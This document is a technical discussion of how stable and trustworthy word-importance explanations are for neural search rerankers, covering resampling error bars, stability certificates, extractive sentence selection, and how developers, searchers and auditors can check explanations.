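Error bars show which weights a reader should ignore. To compute them, the explainer randomly resamples the scored copies, allowing repeats, and refits the surrogate. After a few hundred rounds, the spread of a word's weight estimates its random error, with no further scoring by the reranker. In the idealised case with 100 copies, a word with an estimated weight of 0.05 would have a 95% interval from about −0.15 to 0.25, so its sign is unknown.

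This test shortens the explanation, because many words will fail it. The intervals also need to be wider when more words are tested. If none of the 31 words in the Thai passage affected the score, one or two would still pass by chance with 95% intervals. Using 3.15 standard errors instead of two keeps the chance of any false alarm at about 5%. The intervals also reflect only sampling error. With enough copies, "Jaguar" would get a very narrow interval around −0.05, even though the name raises the score of the full text.

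Adding up the weights of words with the same stem after the fit merges inflected forms with almost no extra computation. Unlike the term-frequency sampler, this method doesn't feed stems to the reranker. But it hides any real difference between the forms, and stemmers make mistakes. One common stemmer reduces "universe" and "university" to the same stem but gives "people" and "persons" different stems. Merging by stem also doesn't combine synonyms such as "several" and "multiple".

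Occlusion has no sampling noise, but it can still be unstable. In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, David Alvarez-Melis and Tommi Jaakkola added random noise to images of handwritten digits. The classifier's probabilities barely changed, but the explanations from LIME and occlusion changed dramatically in some cases. Sampling noise may account for part of the change in LIME's explanations, but not in occlusion's. The document about cars shows how the same thing can happen with text.

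Another remedy is to explain several paraphrases of the document and average the weights, but this takes more work. Ten paraphrases with 2,000 copies each require 20,000 scores, and someone has to check that each paraphrase preserves the meaning and match up the words that changed. Part of any improvement will come from the larger number of copies, so a fair comparison would give the original document 20,000 copies too.

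An average can also hide disagreement between paraphrases. A word with a weight of +0.4 in half the paraphrases and −0.4 in the other half averages 0, the same as a word that never matters, so the explainer should report both the average and how often the weight was positive.

Lakkaraju et al. (2020), in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, go further and fit the explanation to the worst case over a set of adversarial changes. Suppose, as a simplified example, that a word's effect is 0.4 in four versions of a document and −0.2 in a fifth. Averaging gives a weight of 0.28, while minimizing the largest error gives 0.1, halfway between the extremes. One odd version can therefore pull the weight far from the 0.4 that suits the other four. Lakkaraju et al. report much better robustness with no loss of fidelity on the original data, but their experiments did not involve ranking.

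### Why a fixed random seed does not help

A fixed seed makes the explainer remove the same words on every run, so two explanations of the same document are identical, but they are no more accurate. In the idealised case, a word with a true effect of 0.05 gets the wrong sign with about 31% of seeds, and fixing one of those seeds repeats the error on every run.

Fixing the seed is like publishing the same poll of 100 people twice. The two results agree, but the margin of error is just as large. A fixed seed is useful only for reproducing a published result or finding a bug in the software.

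### A certificate for a set of selected words

The remedies so far are meant to make the weights more stable. In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) instead test whether the model's prediction from an explanation's top features stays the same when other features are added back. In one of their examples, LIME selects parts of a photograph from which a classifier still recognises a loggerhead sea turtle, but adding three more parts changes the prediction to "coral reef".

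Earlier work required that no addition of up to $r$ features change the prediction, a condition known as hard stability. Soft stability measures how often the prediction survives. If $S$ is the selected set, $S'$ is a random set that contains $S$ and at most $r$ further features, and $c$ is the predicted class, the stability rate is

$$\tau_r = \Pr\big[c(S') = c(S)\big]$$

The certification procedure draws many such sets, has the model classify each and counts how often the class stays the same. For an error of at most $\varepsilon$ with probability $1 - \delta$, it needs

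$$N \geq \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

sets. With both numbers at 0.05, that is 738, whatever the length of the text. Hard stability takes fewer. If all of 59 random sets keep the prediction, then with 95% confidence at most 5% of the possible additions would change it.

That is weaker than it sounds. If an explanation selected eight of the Thai passage's 31 words, there would be 2,048 ways to add up to three of the others, and 5% of those is about 100. A tester could try all 2,048 for a text this short.

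Jin and colleagues tested the method on images and on 10,653 tweets classified by RoBERTa. For images, LIME and SHAP had higher stability rates than gradient-based explainers, and all of them had higher rates than a random selection. The differences between methods were less clear for tweets. Mild smoothing, which averages the model's predictions over randomly masked inputs, generally raised the stability rate with little loss of accuracy. But smoothing changes the model, and with 32 masked inputs per prediction, as in their stability tests, the smoothed model also takes about 32 times as much compute to run.

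The certificate covers adding words from the same text but not rewording, and it doesn't use the sign or size of the weights once the words are selected. A reranker also has no classes, so a tester would have to define what counts as the same prediction, such as a score within 0.1 of the original.

The guarantee has another gap, because $\tau_r$ compares the prediction after adding words with the one made from the selected words alone, not with the one made from the full text. Suppose an explainer selects only "to", "with" and "an" from the Thai passage. The reranker would probably score those three words near 0, and adding one more word would probably not change that. This useless selection could therefore get a high stability rate. A tester should first check that the selected words alone reproduce the full document's score.

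### Rankers that score only selected sentences

One way to ensure that an explanation includes all the text a ranker used is to give the ranker only that text. *Extractive Explanations for Interpretable Text Ranking* (Leonhardt, Rudra and Anand, 2023) does this with an approach called Select-And-Rank. A small selector scores each sentence of a document against the query, and the $k$ best sentences go to a BERT cross-encoder in their original order. The cross-encoder's score determines the document's rank, and the selected sentences are the explanation.

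Training the two parts together is awkward because the selector either keeps a sentence or drops it, and the usual training method needs quantities that change gradually. During training, the system adds random noise to the selector's scores and replaces the keep-or-drop choice with a smooth approximation. After training, it adds no noise and selects the $k$ sentences with the highest scores.

With 20 sentences, the ranker performed about as well as an ordinary BERT cross-encoder that received the start of each document. The version with the simplest selector had an nDCG of 0.597 against the cross-encoder's 0.581 on the 2019 TREC collection, 0.411 against 0.419 on Core17, and 0.303 against 0.313 on ClueWeb09. nDCG runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents are near the top of the ranking. Quality dropped with fewer than about ten sentences, so shortening the explanation below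 that length makes the ranking worse.

This design guarantees robustness to some edits. The simplest selector scores each sentence separately, from the average of its word vectors. If an edit changes only an unselected sentence and doesn't lift it into the top $k$, the cross-encoder receives the same input and returns the same score. This guarantee doesn't hold for the more complex selector, which processes the document as a whole, so an edit to one sentence can change the scores of others.

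The guarantee doesn't extend to edits within the selected sentences, which can change both the selection and the score. Leonhardt and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully explain what the cross-encoder does with the sentences it receives. It may use only a few of them. The Thai passage has four sentences, so a selection of 20 would include the whole text and explain nothing. The approach also requires replacing the ranker, so it can't be used to explain an existing one.

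The selector can also be wrong. For the claim "Commodore is ranked above a rear admiral", two encyclopedia articles contained the answer. The selector included the sentence that settles the claim from one article, which ranked third, but left out the only relevant sentence from the other, which ranked 23rd. Both explanations were accurate, and the second showed why a good document had ranked so low.

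### Stability without information

An explainer that ignores the reranker and returns the same list for every document passes any robustness test. Nobody would use it, but milder versions of the same trick are easy to overlook. Suppose an explainer mixes its real weights with a fixed list $c$:

$$E_{\text{mix}}(q, D) = (1 - a)\,E(q, D) + a\,c$$

The distance between the explanations of $D$ and $D'$ is then multiplied by $1 - a$. With $a = 0.9$, the explainer looks ten times as stable, although its explanations are no more informative about the reranker. A heavy ridge penalty has a similar effect, since it pulls every weight towards 0. Choosing settings only by stability therefore tends to favour the least informative ones.

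A test of any remedy therefore needs to include changes that ought to alter the explanation. One such change is replacing "Thai" with "Danish" throughout the passage, so that it no longer answers the query. If the reranker's score drops sharply and the explanation stays the same, the explainer has failed. Another is keeping the document but swapping the reranker for an untrained network of the same design. The constant list would fail both tests.

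### When a changed explanation is a fault

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola give two reasons why explanations should be robust. An explanation meant to be valid around an input should stay roughly constant there. And if people want to use a simple explanation to predict what the model would do with similar inputs, it has to hold for those inputs too. In one of their examples, a photograph of a dog and an altered version look almost identical, and the model's probability for the breed changes only from 0.7308 to 0.7307. Yet a gradient-based method gave remarkably different explanations for the two images.

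The second reason applies to EXS and LIRME, whose weights are meant to predict what happens when a word is missing. If replacing another word with a synonym reverses such a prediction, nobody can use it for even a slightly different text.

Hancox-Li (2020), in *Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations*, argues that robustness is desirable to the extent that people want explanations to reveal real patterns in the world. Someone who only wants to know how one model turned an input into an output may not need it.

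The argument rests on a definition of robustness from the philosophy of science, which is broader than stability under edits. In this sense, a result is robust if several at least partly independent methods lead to it. A single method fails if any of its steps fails, but a result that several independent methods agree on is wrong only if all of them are wrong. If three independent methods each err 20% of the time, all three err together 0.8% of the time.

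By this standard, the evidence for "life" and "thai" in the original Thai passage is fairly good, because EXS, LIRME and occlusion all put both words in their top three. "Sanuk" fails the standard because LIRME ranked it first, while the other two methods counted it against the passage. But the three methods are only partly independent, since they all delete or mask words and could share any errors that causes.

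Hancox-Li applies the definition to models as well. Equally accurate models can work differently and so suggest different explanations. In one analysis of reoffending data, among models of almost equal accuracy, those that relied more on race relied less on criminal history. An explanation can be perfectly faithful to one such model without showing which factor really matters. The results of Leonhardt and colleagues suggest that rankers can differ in the same way. For more than 90% of the documents, their selector chose some text that the ordinary BERT ranker did not receive, yet the two ranked about equally well.

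Agarwal cites both works for the statement that robustness is desirable but leaves out the condition. The two works are closer to each other than that summary suggests, because Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also raise the counter-case. They imagine an image classifier that relies partly on background noise, which matters for one image but not for the next. They see no absolute answer to whether an explanation should include that noise. It probably should if the goal is to find faults in the model, but not if the goal is to understand the subject matter, in which case the explanation may have to be more robust than the model.

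The equivalent in search is a fragile reranker, whose score changes sharply after a harmless edit. A steady explanation hides this weakness, and averaging over paraphrases would obscure the effect of the edit that exposed it. The edit itself is then a better explanation than a list of words. As Anand and colleagues point out, an adversarial example shows which small change is enough to alter a ranking, and anyone can confirm it by scoring the two texts.

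Hancox-Li also objects that a local explanation can't be checked against the black box, so we can't tell which of two conflicting explanations describes it better. This seems too pessimistic for rerankers, because masking a word in both versions of the document often shows which of two opposite signs for it matches the reranker's behaviour on the full text.

Whether a changed explanation is a fault therefore depends on what the explanation is for and on whether the reranker's behavior also changed, which a tester can partly measure.

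### A developer looking for faults

A single word list can help a developer find a problem. Agarwal's EXS list included a stray field name and document number, which showed that the input contained extra text. That inference would hold even if every weight in the list were noise.

Inferences from the weights need more care. To test whether explanations can expose a fault, Leonhardt and colleagues added the sentence "THIS IS A BUG" to every relevant document in the training and test data. The ranker learned to detect the sentence and put a relevant document first for every test query. The ranker's own selector gave the planted sentence the highest importance in all but very few cases, so a developer would have seen the problem at once. However, the fault was as blatant as possible and the explanation came from that selector, so the experiment doesn't show that EXS or LIRME would find a subtler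 fault.

Before acting on a suspicious weight, the developer should mask the word in the otherwise intact document and rescore the document. If the score changes as the weight predicts, the developer should try other documents containing the word, because a fault worth fixing should recur. A word that passes the masking test only in the original wording may still point to a real weakness, so the developer shouldn't discard it as unstable.

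Hancox-Li argues that a faithful explanation is enough for checking what a model does, but that improving the model requires patterns that hold beyond that one model. A developer who wants to change the training data because of an explanation's word list should first retrain the reranker with a few different seeds, since the seed alone can reverse a reranker's preferences.

### A searcher judging a result

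A searcher uses an explanation to decide whether a result is worth opening. A single list can support the claim that certain words in the document probably helped it rank, but it can't show that the document is correct or answers the question. Negative weights are riskier still, because a searcher may take them to mean that the document is off-topic.

Searchers can't run the checks themselves, so the search engine's provider has to run them in advance. The provider should measure, on documents from the same collection, how often words keep the same sign across repeated runs and harmless edits, then show only the words that pass. User ratings can't replace these checks, because a plausible list can get good ratings even if it is wrong. In a study that Anand and colleagues describe, users rated EXS about as complete and transparent as a search system that ranks with interpretable features,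 though less interpretable.

Whole sentences are probably better for this use, because a searcher can read them and judge their relevance directly. Leonhardt and colleagues had 80 people judge whether documents were relevant to a query, using either the full text or 5, 10 or 15 selected sentences. Accuracy was about the same in every version, and people took less time with shorter texts. The study measured how useful the sentences were, which is mostly what a searcher needs. It did not measure whether they accounted for the ranker's decision.

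### An auditor checking for improper grounds

In Agarwal's example, an auditor would want to know whether a job platform's ranking of CVs reflects skills or social bias. Auditing is the most demanding use of explanations, because the company that supplies the explanation may have a stake in what it shows.

A single list of top ten words with no sensitive terms in it proves very little. A word outside the top ten can still affect the score, and so can a proxy, such as the name of a girls' school in place of the applicant's gender. The company can also run the explanation with several random seeds and choose which result to present. If a word with a small true effect gets the wrong sign with 31% of seeds, the chance that at least one of ten seeds gives the wrong sign is about 98%.

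People find such explanations convincing. Hancox-Li describes an experiment by Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani with a model that decides whether to release defendants on bail. Participants found explanations that left out race and gender much more acceptable than ones that mentioned them, although all the explanations described the same model with similar accuracy.

The auditor should therefore run the explainer independently, or at least fix the method, settings and seeds before anyone sees a result, and require every run to be reported. Even then, a large negative weight on a word such as "women's" only justifies further investigation, because the weight could come from noise or a poor fit.

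The stronger test, which needs no explainer, is to change everything that indicates gender in a large number of CVs, leave the qualifications alone, and compare the scores and ranks. The auditor has to change all the indications together. If a CV mentions both a women's chess club and a girls' school, removing only one may leave the score unchanged, and the auditor could wrongly conclude that neither matters. Word lists from many CVs can suggest indications the auditor had not thought of.
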